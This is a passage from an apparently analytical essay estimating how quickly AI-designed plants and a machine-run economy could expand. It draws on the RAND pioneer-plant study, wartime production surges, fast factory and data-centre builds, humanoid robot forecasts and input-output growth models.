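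Most of these projects had several problems at once, so solving only one might not have helped much. The table also includes the Tangshan steel plant, which missed its Soviet training, and the Taiyuan steel plant, which lost its Soviet furnace in a fire.

| Case | Missing know-how | Missing inputs or infrastructure | Weak organisation | Lack of finance or demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ajaokuta | Little experience of managing large projects | **Railway, ore and coking coal** | **Poor coordination, corruption** | Oil income fell during construction |
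| Delta Steel | | **Suitable ore** | Poor planning of supplies | |
| Morogoro | Little experience of maintaining the machines | Spare parts | **Poor management, unsuitable building** | Shortage of foreign currency |
| Indian cotton mills | Disputed | | **Management or working practices (disputed)** | |
| Spey engine in China | **Making alloys and precision parts** | Specialist suppliers | | **No aircraft ready for the engine** |
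| TSMC Arizona (late) | Installing equipment | **Experienced local builders** | Unfamiliar permits and rules | |
| Northvolt | **Making cells reliably at scale** | | Expanded too early | Lost orders, then ran out of cash |
| Tangshan | **Soviet training** | | | |
| Taiyuan | Soviet training | **Soviet furnace** | | |

Bold type marks the causes that were probably most important. The table can't show how often each cause leads to failure, because failed projects are documented very unevenly. Ajaokuta and Northvolt are well documented because they publicly lost billions, while the owners of a small factory that never worked properly have little reason to publish its history.

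## Statistics on plant projects and on the cost of transfer

Well-known projects tend to be triumphs or scandals, so they are a poor guide to how often plants run late or produce too little. The record of ordinary pioneer plants is a better guide for AI designs. Pohang, Togliatti and the Soviet steelworks in China copied processes that already worked elsewhere, whereas a design far better than any human engineer's would probably include steps that nobody had ever run.

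### The RAND study

Merrow and colleagues did their 1981 study at RAND, an American research organisation. The US government was about to subsidise plants that would turn coal and shale into liquid fuel, and needed to know how far to trust forecasts of their cost and output. Few such plants existed, so RAND asked oil, chemical and minerals companies about comparable ones. Thirty-four companies supplied confidential records on 44 plants in the United States and Canada, with about 400 items per plant. Assembling the records for one plant typically took six months. The average plant cost $175 million in 1980 dollars.

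The sample wasn't random. RAND asked for plants with some new technology but let the companies choose which ones to submit, on condition that they didn't pick a plant just because it had gone badly. Another 14 plants were left out because key figures were missing. Every plant in the sample had opened, so it could not have included a project like Ajaokuta.

Owners usually assume that a plant will produce 85–95% of its rated output and lose the rest to maintenance. In the second six months after start-up, 22 of the 43 plants with production records produced less than 85% of their rated output. The average was 72%, up from about 40% in the first three months. Ten plants produced less than half. Owners later lowered the official rating of many of those ten plants and lost money on most of them.

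Low output is expensive because the owner has already paid for the whole plant. Merrow and colleagues give the example of a $1.6 billion plant that makes oil from shale. Running at 85% of its rated capacity, it could earn a 15% return by selling oil at just under $40 a barrel, but at 50% it would need more than $60. So a design that looks much cheaper than existing ones may cost more in its first plant.

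Forecasts of building costs were also too low. The earliest estimates averaged 49% of the final cost, even after the researchers removed the effects of inflation, strikes and new regulations. Estimates averaged 78% at the end of project definition and 93% when engineering was nearly complete. Vague plans caused some of this error, which an AI system that produced detailed drawings at once would avoid. The novelty of the process caused the rest.

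### What predicted poor performance

The researchers compared output with more than twenty features of the plants and their development. Larger plants did no worse than small ones. Four features together explained about 90% of the differences in output:

output = 85.8 − 9.7*N* + 0.33*B* − 4.1*W* − 17.9*S*.

Output is the plant's production in the second six months, as a percentage of its rating. *N* is the number of process steps that no commercial plant had used before. *B* is the percentage of the plant's heat and material balances that engineers took from existing plants instead of calculating from theory. These balances describe how much material and energy enters and leaves each step, and engineers use them to size the equipment. *W* is a score from 0 to 5 for how much trouble waste handling caused during development. *S* is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 if it processes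 liquids or gases.

A cement works processes solids, so *S* is 1. Suppose that one works copies existing plants throughout. It has no new steps, all of its balances come from working plants, and its waste score is 1. The equation predicts

85.8 − 0 + 33 − 4.1 − 17.9 = 96.8% of rated output.

Now suppose that an AI system designs a works with three new steps. Engineers can take only 40% of the balances from existing plants, and the waste score is 2. The prediction becomes

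85.8 − 29.1 + 13.2 − 8.2 − 17.9 = 43.8%.

The novel works would have to be more than twice as large to make the same amount of cement in those months.

The equation is unreliable at the extremes. For a fully proven plant that processes liquids and has no problems with waste, it predicts 119% of rated output. The actual averages are more reliable. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94%, and those with at least one averaged 66%. In the investment formula that gave 8.3% growth for an East Asian economy, a drop from 94% to 66% at every plant would raise the capital-output ratio from 3 to about 4.3 and cut growth to 4.4% a year. Growth would fall that far only if every plant the economy built were a pioneer plant and none were ever fixed.

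The number of new steps predicted output better than the share of steps that were new. Merrow and colleagues attribute this to how the steps in a process plant are linked, since the failure of one major step can stop the rest. If each new step had a 90% chance of working, a plant with five of them would have a 59% chance of all five working, however many proven steps it also had. The plants that produced less than 40% of their rated output had at least four new steps, and engineers had calculated most of their balances from theory. Some companies had introduced several new steps together when they could have tried them one at a time. An AI system asked to design the best possible cement works might well do the same.

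The study counted a step as new until a commercial plant had used it, even if it had already worked in a pilot plant.

The 15 plants that processed solids had the most trouble, averaging 49% of rated output compared with 84% for the others. Only two of the 15 reached 85%. Part of the gap arose because engineers had real data for only about a quarter of the balances in these plants. Merrow (1986), in *A Quantitative Assessment of R&D Requirements for Solids Processing Technology*, traced the main problems to physical and mechanical difficulties, such as abrasion and materials handling, rather than chemistry. An AI system could therefore predict the reactions in a kiln perfectly and still design a chute that clogs with damp limestone. Cement, steel and mining all depend on moving solids, so this weakness matters more for heavy industry than the overall average suggests.

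The equation probably fits the 43 plants better than it would fit others. The researchers chose the best four measures from a long list, so some of the fit is likely to be luck. Engineers also scored the waste problems after the plants had opened, when they already knew how each plant had performed. Merrow and colleagues suggest that companies estimate a similar equation from their own records before relying on exact numbers. The finding that new steps reduce output is much more secure.

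### Removing design time

The study also recorded how long each stage of a project took.

| Stage | Average (months) | Range (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 25 | 0–170 |
| Project definition | 14 | 0–54 |
| Detailed engineering | 20 | 4–57 |
| Construction | 24 | 4–53 |
| Start-up | 7 | 1–34 |
| Total | 90 | |

If the first three stages took no time at all, construction and start-up would still take 31 months. The project would finish 2.9 times as fast, even though design had become infinitely fast. The general rule, known in computing as Amdahl's law, is

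speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

where *p* is the share of the original time that goes on the work being accelerated, and *s* is how many times faster that work becomes. Here *p* is 59/90, or about 0.66. With design ten times faster, the speed-up is 1 / (0.34 + 0.066), or about 2.4. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the first tenfold improvement.

| Change | Months left | Speed-up |
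|---|---|---|
| Research takes no time | 65 | 1.4 |
| Research and engineering take no time | 45 | 2.0 |
| Research, definition and engineering are ten times faster | 37 | 2.4 |
| Research, definition and engineering take no time | 31 | 2.9 |
| As above, and construction and start-up take half as long | 15.5 | 5.8 |

The 31-month figure is optimistic in one respect, because project definition includes choosing a site and testing the soil. If project definition took as long as before, the total would be 45 months.

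Adding up the stages also overstates how long projects took, because some stages overlapped. Builders usually started before engineers had finished half the design, although they might wait longer at a pioneer plant. If builders started halfway through the 20 months of engineering, the whole project would take 80 months, and removing the design work would save 49 months instead of 59.

The projects also varied widely around these averages. Standard plants needed no research, while one project spent 14 years on it. A new process would probably need more than the average 25 months of research, which gives AI more time to save. But some of that research consists of running test equipment, which would still take time unless simulation could replace it.

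Better designs could also shorten start-up. Owners had planned for start-up to take about three and a half months, but the average was seven because a few plants had long delays. Faulty design generally caused the most serious problems, since builders might have to alter the plant before it could run. Construction delays, by contrast, usually came from late materials, labour shortages, low productivity, bad weather and strikes.

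Construction can also take less than 24 months, and some recent factories have gone up in far less. The economist David Teece studied 20 projects that used American technology in plants abroad, and reported in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (2008) that companies could finish sooner by spending more. An owner who expected huge profits from an AI-designed plant would have more reason to pay for speed.

Merrow and colleagues expect later plants of the same design to perform much better than the first, but only if the owner waits until the first plant has run, passes its lessons on to the next project, and avoids adding more untested improvements. If design took no time, the first plant would finish starting up after 31 months, and a second plant begun then would finish after 62 months, or just over five years. An owner could instead build ten plants at once and have them all in under three years, at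 the risk of repeating the same mistake in all ten. For a process with many new steps, building one plant first may produce more output in the long run.

### Later evidence on plant projects

Newer evidence supports the general pattern RAND found but doesn't confirm the exact numbers. In *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities*, Hess (1985) found that innovative process plants typically take four or five years to overcome their basic performance problems. Merrow and colleagues had likewise concluded that plants rarely improve much after the first year without substantial further investment. Even if a novel plant could be designed instantly, it might therefore need two years of construction and several more years of repairs before it ran well.

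According to IPA's *A Changed Landscape for the Chemicals & Petrochemicals Industry*, more than 80% of chemical projects start to fall behind schedule during engineering. On average, they finish detailed engineering 32% behind schedule and the whole project almost as far behind. Drawings reach the site late or contain errors, so builders do jobs out of order and have to redo some of them.

This makes the 31-month estimate look slightly pessimistic. If an AI system delivered correct drawings on time, builders would waste less of the 24 months that construction now takes. IPA sells advice on managing such projects, so it has an interest in emphasising these problems, but it has access to records that companies rarely publish.

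The newer studies are not fully independent of the original. RAND also published Hess's review and Merrow's work on solids, and Merrow later founded IPA. None of the newer studies tests the 1981 equation on a new set of plants.

Two recent factories fit the pattern. TSMC's Arizona factory, which copied an existing process, did far better than Northvolt's, which made battery cells of the company's own design. TSMC also had far more experience and money, so the novelty of Northvolt's cells can't explain the whole difference.

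### The cost of transferring know-how

Even a proven process can be expensive to move to another country. Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured what it cost companies to transfer manufacturing know-how between countries. Von Hippel (1994), in *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, reports that across Teece's 26 projects, transfer averaged 19% of total project cost and ranged from 2% to 59%. These figures cover know-how such as production methods and quality control, but not equipment, blueprints or technical specifications. They therefore measure what a buyer might still have to pay for after receiving a complete design.

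At the average share of 19%, transferring the know-how for a $175 million plant costs about $33 million. If AI systems could provide the same know-how for free, a company could build about 23% more plants with the same budget, which is a fairly modest gain. For a project at the top of the range, where transfer took 59% of the cost, it could build about 2.4 times as many.

The saving in time could be quite different from the saving in cost. Fifty instructors working for one month cost about as much as five working for ten months, but the trainees may be ready much sooner. AI tutors could give every worker individual lessons at once, though a crew would still have to wait for the kiln to heat up before practising on it.

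Transfers should get cheaper with repetition, because the supplier has already written the manuals and seen the common mistakes. Pohang's second phase went up faster than its first, probably in part because the Koreans had learned a lot. Nobody would have that experience with an entirely new AI design, so its first transfer would probably cost more than later ones.

Von Hippel calls information "sticky" when it is expensive to move to the person who needs it in a usable form. One reason is that people don't know which details matter. A scientist quoted in the paper explained why a gravitational-wave detector was hard to copy. The crucial detail might be how a colleague had glued on the sensors, and the colleague might forget to mention that the technician always weighed them down with a copy of a physics journal.

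Von Hippel also describes a study he did with Marcie Tyre of 27 faults in machines that assembled circuit boards. The engineers who diagnosed the faults moved between the factory and their laboratory, two or three hours apart by car, about twice per fault on average and up to seven times. No single fact was very hard to send to the laboratory, but the engineers couldn't tell which facts they needed until they had run some tests. An AI system connected to the machines could save most of the driving, but someone would still have to install the right sensors and sometimes take a machine apart.

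### How long technologies take to reach other countries

Studies of whole countries find much longer delays. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, examined 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, although they adopted newer technologies faster. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends this research to 31 technologies, including recent digital and energy technologies. Across 139 countries, it finds an average lag of 41 years and confirms that lags have shortened.

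These lags are poor forecasts of how long a particular plant would take to build, because they start when someone invents the technology, which may be long before it is cheap or reliable enough for most countries to want it. A full 90-month project would account for only a sixth of the 45 years. The rest includes the time before anyone decides to build, which could shrink a great deal if an AI system offered a design that was already cheap and well suited to local conditions.

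Comin and Hobijn count their lags from the invention of a technology. The shorter gap of six to eight years between slow and fast adopters of computers, the internet and mobile phones compares countries with each other, so it is the better guide to how far a poorer country might fall behind once the leading countries start using AI designs.

*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) finds that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt new technologies, but falling further behind in how widely they eventually use them. In the paper's model, changes in these two patterns account for 80% of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820. The later working paper similarly finds that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced economies do.

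In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrink by about 4% a year, which would halve them in 17 years. They shrink three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Even so, a country might open its first AI-designed steelworks within a few years and still make most of its steel in old furnaces decades later, because a furnace its owner has already paid for can stay profitable long after a better one exists.

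## Emergency production and the fastest recent factories

The plants in RAND's study took an average of two years to build, but they were built for ordinary companies that watched their costs. Governments and companies have paid heavily for speed during wars and, recently, in the race to build AI data centres. The owners of AI designs would probably do the same if those designs promised huge profits or a military advantage.

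### Output after a sudden rise in demand

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) compares production growth before and after six sudden rises in demand. It expresses growth as a yearly multiplier (the 1 + *g* of the doubling-time formula), so a multiplier of 2.8 means that factories made 2.8 times as much each year as the year before. For American fighter planes, the multiplier rose from 1.25 to 2.8, which cut the doubling time from about three years to eight months.

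| Product | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 37 months | 8 months |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 9 months | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 30 months | 13 months |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 | 4.65 | No growth | 5 months |
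| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 | 1.7 | No growth | 16 months |
| Small camera-guided drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 80 months | 30 months |

Output of even the slowest-growing of these products doubled in about half the time that South Korean manufacturing took during its boom. A single product can grow this fast because it takes workers, steel and buildings away from other uses. American car makers, for example, stopped making cars and turned their factories over to tanks and aircraft, which most of them had never made before. *The World War II US Rubber Famine* (Field 2026) finds that total factor productivity in American manufacturing fell between 1941 and 1945, mainly because firms had switched from goods they knew well to unfamiliar ones.

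The drone figure of 32% growth a year looks too low, because Denain and Rivière also report that production of these drones began in small workshops and rose to more than two million a year.

### Synthetic rubber

Synthetic rubber production grew fastest, but only because it started from almost nothing. By April 1942 Japan had cut the United States off from 97% of its natural rubber. Synthetic rubber needed two main ingredients, styrene and a gas called butadiene. Chemical companies already sold styrene, but butadiene had no other commercial use, so hardly anyone had experience making it.

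Butadiene could be made from petroleum or alcohol. Petroleum plants were expected to be cheaper in the long run, but nobody had tried the process on a large scale. Alcohol plants were simpler and cheaper to build, though their raw material cost more. Standard Oil of New Jersey, which wanted a market for its refinery by-products, drew up a national programme that relied entirely on petroleum. Jesse Jones, the official who controlled the money, cancelled it in February 1941 because he thought the plants were a waste. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, construction had not begun on any butadiene plant.

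The government later added alcohol plants to the programme. The first butadiene plant was ready in April 1943, at most 16 months after its builders started. All three of the big alcohol plants opened that year and produced far more than their rated capacity. The three largest petroleum plants didn't start production until 1944 and never reached theirs. By the end of June 1944, the alcohol plants had made about three-quarters of all the butadiene.

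Wartime priority didn't remove this pattern, which Merrow and colleagues later found in pioneer plants too. Novelty may not be the only reason for it, since the petroleum plants were also more complicated to engineer. But a government in a hurry with an excellent, untried AI design for a chemical plant would face much the same choice, and might be wise to build some plants of the older kind as well.

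### Liberty ships and learning curves

Liberty ships were simple cargo ships that American yards built to a single design. Sixteen yards delivered 2,580 of the standard version in about four years. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson 1997) gives figures for the four largest yards.

| Yard | Days to build first ship | Days to build last ship | Fewest days | Labour hours, first ship | Labour hours, last ship |
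|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship (Los Angeles) | 273 | 48 | 31 | 1,735,000 | 475,000 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 159 | 27 | 25 | 1,164,000 | 352,000 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 244 | 40 | 28 | 1,199,000 | 465,000 |
| Oregon | 253 | 25 | 20 | 1,058,000 | 530,000 |

The record for Richmond leaves out a ship that the yard put together in seven days as a publicity stunt.

Much of the time saved came from building large sections of each ship further inland and then lifting them onto the slipway, where workers welded them together. A yard's output depends on how many slipways it has and how long each ship occupies one. A yard with 16 slipways can launch about 97 ships a year if each ship occupies a slipway for 60 days, and twice as many if each occupies it for 30.

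Engineers describe this sort of improvement with a learning curve, also called Wright's law after Theodore Wright, who noticed it in aircraft factories in the 1930s. If the first unit takes *C*₁ hours of labour, the *n*th unit takes

*C*ₙ = *C*₁ · *n*^(−*b*).

Each time cumulative output doubles, labour per unit falls by the same proportion, 1 − 2^(−*b*). Calship built 336 Liberty ships, and its figures give a *b* of about 0.22, or a 14% fall per doubling. On that curve, labour per ship falls by 40% between the first ship and the tenth, and by another 40% between the tenth and the hundredth. A yard that builds hundreds of ships can therefore improve a great deal, but if steelworks followed the same curve, a company building its third would need only about 22% less labour than for its first.

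Thompson doubts that learning explains the curve. Calship laid its first keel in May 1941, four months after work on the yard began and long before it was finished. The first contracts covered only a third of what the government eventually invested in the yard, and the rest paid for things like bigger cranes and more welding equipment. Perhaps half of the productivity gain arose because the first dozen or so ships had taken so much labour. Quality also suffered. Managers paid workers extra for speed, supervision was poor, and more than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, some disastrous.

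After allowing for all this, Thompson found almost nothing left to attribute to learning at Calship. He softened that conclusion in a 2001 version of the study, arguing that earlier researchers had greatly overestimated learning. Some of the investment may have come from experience, if managers discovered which cranes they needed by building ships without them. Thompson replies that the major investments followed sudden increases in government orders.

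In a broader study, *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) found a larger role for experience, using data on more than 500 American military products. In peacetime, experience usually builds up steadily, so its effect is hard to separate from that of general technical progress. Wartime orders rose and fell abruptly, which makes the two easier to distinguish. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and then dropped sharply, but the hours needed for each car kept falling. Across all the products, Lafond and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to progress that would have happened anyway. Their measure of experience includes any investment that came with it, so the result is compatible with Thompson's.

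Pressure seems to help too. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) finds that American aircraft plants improved most when orders strained their capacity. They changed their production methods, bought more parts from outside suppliers and cut absenteeism. Plants with spare capacity may have had little reason to make these changes.

### Building factories in China and the West

Tesla's car factory in Shanghai is often cited as an example of how fast a modern plant can be built. Builders broke ground in January 2019. Denain and Rivière put the time from then to trial production at eight months, while Tesla's *Q3 2019 Update* (2019) gives ten months until the factory was ready for production. According to Fortune's *Tesla Just Delivered Its First China-Built Cars in Shanghai* (2019), the company delivered the first 15 cars, to its own employees, on 30 December. Tesla had made its deal to build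 the factory in July 2018, so it took about 14 months from the deal to the first trial cars and 17 months to the first deliveries.

The local authorities made Tesla's fast construction in Shanghai possible. The public consultation on the factory's environmental impact was due to last ten working days, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Gigafactory Shanghai*, and Chinese banks lent Tesla much of the money. BloombergQuint's *Elon Musk Set Up His Shanghai Gigafactory in Record Time* reports that it took 168 working days to get from permits to an electricity supply, which one analyst called fast "even by Chinese standards". Crews worked around the clock. Tesla also had suppliers nearby. Pandaily's *Tesla Shanghai Factory Ready for Production* notes that LG Chem had already begun mass-producing the batteries and that the glassmaker Saint-Gobain had built a factory in the city.

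Tesla was also copying a car it already made in California. It reported that the Shanghai plant cost about 65% less per unit of capacity than its American production of the same model. Cheap Chinese construction can't account for all of that, because Tesla expected a new line in California, designed with lessons from Shanghai, to cost about 50% less. If every kind of capital became 65% cheaper for the same output, the investment formula that gave 8.3% growth for an East Asian economy would give 33%. This assumption is generous because few companies have as much room to improve as Tesla did after its first attempt.

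Other factories in China have also been built quickly. Tesla's second factory in Shanghai, which makes large batteries, turned out its first product nine months after construction began, according to Lin-gang Special Area's *Tesla Shanghai Gigafactory marks 4 million vehicles*. Denain and Rivière estimate that new factories in China usually take 10 to 12 months, or as little as six to nine if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries they take two years or more.

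Nobody has built identical factories in China and the West, so the reasons for the difference in build times have to be inferred. American companies can refit an existing car plant in six to ten months, and Ford converted a very large one in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Installing a production line in America therefore takes about as long as building an entire factory in China. This suggests that most of the extra time in the West is spent on permits, construction, and power and water connections, which a refit avoids. But a refitted plant also keeps its trained workers and suppliers, so some of the extra time may come from having to find them for a new plant. TSMC's delays in Arizona, for example, came partly from a shortage of people who knew how to install its equipment.

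If an industrial base could copy itself in a year, cutting the construction delay from two years to one would shorten its doubling time from 1.6 years to 1.2.

### AI data centres

A data centre produces computation, but like a factory it needs a building, a lot of electricity and expensive equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If that hardware is useful for five years, leaving it idle for a month wastes about $500 million, so owners will pay a lot to open a month sooner.

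The most famous quick build is Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI (now part of SpaceX). BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that xAI put it inside a former Electrolux factory. An industry analysis quoted in OODA Loop's *xAI's Colossus 2* is therefore misleading when it says that xAI erected the centre "from scratch in 122 days". The centre also opened with only about 100,000 chips and, going by Epoch AI's dates, took about five more months to reach 200,000. It was still an impressive achievement, since other companies had told xAI to expect 24 months.

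For Colossus 2, xAI bought a warehouse in March 2025 and had 200 megawatts running six months later. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* reports that rivals took around 15 months to build comparable clusters, and that xAI might reach a gigawatt after three more months. xAI missed that date, and in May 2026 Quartz (2026) still described a gigawatt as a projection, with a target of 12 months. The time from the start of construction to one gigawatt at the large American sites that Epoch AI tracks ranges from one year, the projection for Colossus 2, to 3.6 years.

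These times can leave out a year or more spent finding a site and ordering equipment, because Epoch AI usually dates the start of construction from the first land clearing that shows up in satellite images or permits. Some waits are longer than the two to four years for large transformers. By 2025 the main makers of large gas turbines had orders stretching towards the end of the decade. In 2024 the utility that serves northern Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, warned that big new sites might wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Advanced chips take several months to make even when a chip factory has room for the order, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

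The fastest builders avoid these queues by using existing equipment. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* reports that xAI acquired energy infrastructure across the state line in Mississippi, which also helped it avoid local permitting rules and angered environmental groups. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was to start on its own gas generators and connect to the grid later, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. OpenAI's site in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably draw power through a substation that already serves a factory there. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* adds that Lordstown has since banned further data centres.

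There are only so many empty factories with a good power supply, so later builders will probably find it harder to move this fast. Many projects never start. SynMax, a company that sells construction data, counted nearly 600 projects, totalling over 30 gigawatts, that developers had said would open in 2026. It now expects around 200 projects, totalling about 10 gigawatts, to open that year. Developers often announce sites before they have a power supply or a tenant, so some were probably never serious.

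AI data centres have nevertheless grown very fast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing capacity every seven. Power therefore grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing 3.3-fold, so computing per unit of power improved by a factor of about 1.4. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for roughly 30% of the growth in computing, and larger sites for the rest. The largest site may not be typical, and the computing boom is still a small part of the economy. Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking doubled from 0.7% to 1.4% of American GDP, and six more doublings would take it to about 90%.

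### A forecast for robots

Denain and Rivière apply this sort of evidence to humanoid robots. Companies made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly for research and marketing. Denain and Rivière assume that robots become able to do most manual work, and that demand starts rising rapidly at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year.

Their first method extrapolates from past demand shocks, which raised the yearly production multiplier by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the cases they consider most comparable. This range excludes synthetic rubber, which accelerated much more, and drones, which accelerated less. They assume that humanoid production would otherwise double every nine months, a yearly multiplier of 2.5, so a shock would raise it to between 3.5 and 5.5. Three years of growth at those rates gives roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

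Their second method, which counts factories and parts, gives lower numbers. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while anything above 15 million would need unusual luck. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, which leaves only about two years of rapid growth.

Factory space shouldn't be the main problem. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet. Car factories make about one vehicle a year for every ten square feet, so that much space now produces about 11 million vehicles a year, roughly an eighth of world output. Companies could convert some of those car plants. But the estimate relies on the American robot maker Agility getting 6,000 robots a year out of a factory that currently makes 150 to 500.

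The tightest limit on humanoid production is the supply of reducers, precision gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into the slow, strong movement a joint needs. A fairly basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about 3 million a year, enough for only 500,000 humanoids even if robot makers bought every one. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise reducer production 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids. A thirtyfold rise in three years means tripling every year, slightly faster than American fighter production grew during the war. Robots with highly dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers, which would cut the upper figure to about 5 million.

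The forecast assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run everything, and it leaves out robots that help build more robots. Better management by AI could help from the start, perhaps by finding new suppliers or designing robots that need fewer gears. Robot labour would matter later, once there were enough robots. Factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need between 40,000 and 120,000 staff, so about 1% of one year's output could replace all of them. The mines, steelworks and gear makers that supply those factories would need many more workers.

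## Models of an economy that builds itself

Wartime aircraft factories and recent AI data centres grew quickly by drawing workers, steel and machinery from a much larger economy. A whole economy has no larger one to draw on, so it can grow only as fast as it makes its own machines and finds people to run them. Several economists and forecasters have calculated how fast it would grow if machines could also do those people's work.

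### Growth without a fixed workforce

A company that builds a second cement works needs a second crew. It can order another kiln, but a new worker takes about twenty years to raise and educate. If robots and AI systems could do every job at the works, the company could order the crew along with the kiln. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock, in place of people who cost $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. Owners would therefore want to buy such robots, but none exists yet, and the calculation doesn't estimate when anyone will be able to make one.

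The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, work out how cheap the machines would have to be. In their simplest model, which has no technical progress, output grows by more than 30% a year if

*c* < 150,000 · *s*^(10/7),

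where *c* is the cost in dollars of the hardware that does one worker's job and *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. They put *c* at about $15,000, based on the price of AI chips and a rough estimate of how much computing a human brain does. The economy would then have to invest at least 20% of its output. If the brain does ten times as much computing, which they consider possible, even investing everything would barely be enough. They also leave out robot bodies. Adding $30,000 for one raises the required share to 43%, slightly less than Singapore invested in 1984.

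Models like this treat all capital as interchangeable, so spare office blocks can make up for a shortage of machine tools. Binder's method distinguishes between different kinds of capital.

### The von Neumann growth rate

An input-output table records what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points. Binder combines the American table for 2017 with government records of each industry's equipment and buildings and how quickly they wear out.

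The calculation is easiest to follow in an economy with only two industries, steel and machines, where machines do all the work. Suppose making $100 worth of machines uses up $50 worth of steel. Each $1 of yearly output requires $2 worth of machines in a steelworks and $1 worth in a machine factory. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

| Industry | Output per year | Machines in use | Machines worn out per year |
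|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | $50 | $100 | $10 |
| Machines | $100 | $100 | $10 |
| Total machines | | $200 | $20 |

The factories make $100 worth of machines a year. Of these, $20 worth replace worn-out machines and $80 worth add to a stock of $200, so the economy grows by 40% a year. If each new machine starts work as soon as it leaves the factory, growth compounds continuously and the economy doubles every 1.7 years (ln 2 / 0.4).

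This is the economy's von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which it can expand if it reinvests everything. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate it. If people consumed half of the $80, growth would fall to 20%. If the two industries also needed $20 worth of robots, the stock would be $220 and growth would be about 35%.

The rate also depends on the mix of industries. Suppose the steelworks held only $50 of the $200 worth of machines. They could make only $25 worth of steel, enough for $50 worth of machines, and most of the machine factories would stand idle. After replacing worn-out machines, the economy would have $30 worth left to add, so it would grow by only 15% until it had built more steelworks.

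With hundreds of industries, the same reasoning becomes an equation between lists of numbers:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*.

*x* lists the output of every industry. Per dollar of output, the table *A* gives the materials each industry uses up, *D* gives the equipment it must replace, and *K* gives the equipment it must hold. In the equation, everything the economy makes goes into materials, replacements or growth at rate *g*. A computer solves for the one growth rate at which every industry can expand together.

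### Results for the American economy

The 2017 table covers 402 industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which gives Binder's full method, uses 398 of them. The results depend on how many hours a week plants run, so the table below shows doubling times in years for three cases. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

| | Today's hours | Around the clock, with normal stoppages | No stoppages at all |
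|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computing at their estimated cost | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Materials wait six months for structures, one month for equipment | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

In the shorter article, Binder says that output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays. If the economy reinvests half its output, he puts the doubling time at 20 months, but that figure apparently leaves out delays and more expensive resources. With all these factors included, two to three years is a better summary of the model's doubling time, unless machines can run almost without stopping.

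Even doubling in three years is much faster than the East Asian tigers managed, since they took eight to ten years to double their output. Higher investment explains most of the difference. The investment formula that gave 8.3% growth for an East Asian economy investing 40% of its output gives 28% growth if all output is invested. The rest of the increase comes from needing less capital per unit of output, because a machine economy doesn't need more houses or shops and its factories run at night.

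The self-building economy would have a very different mix of industries from today's. Machinery would rise from 1% of output to 17% and construction from 5% to nearly 20%, while robots would account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. In the fuller results, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years for plants that run around the clock. These results don't really support the claim in Binder's article that such a rise would make little difference to growth.

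Other rich countries give similar results, although their tables are less detailed. With free labour, the growth rate ranges from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding two countries with unreliable data.

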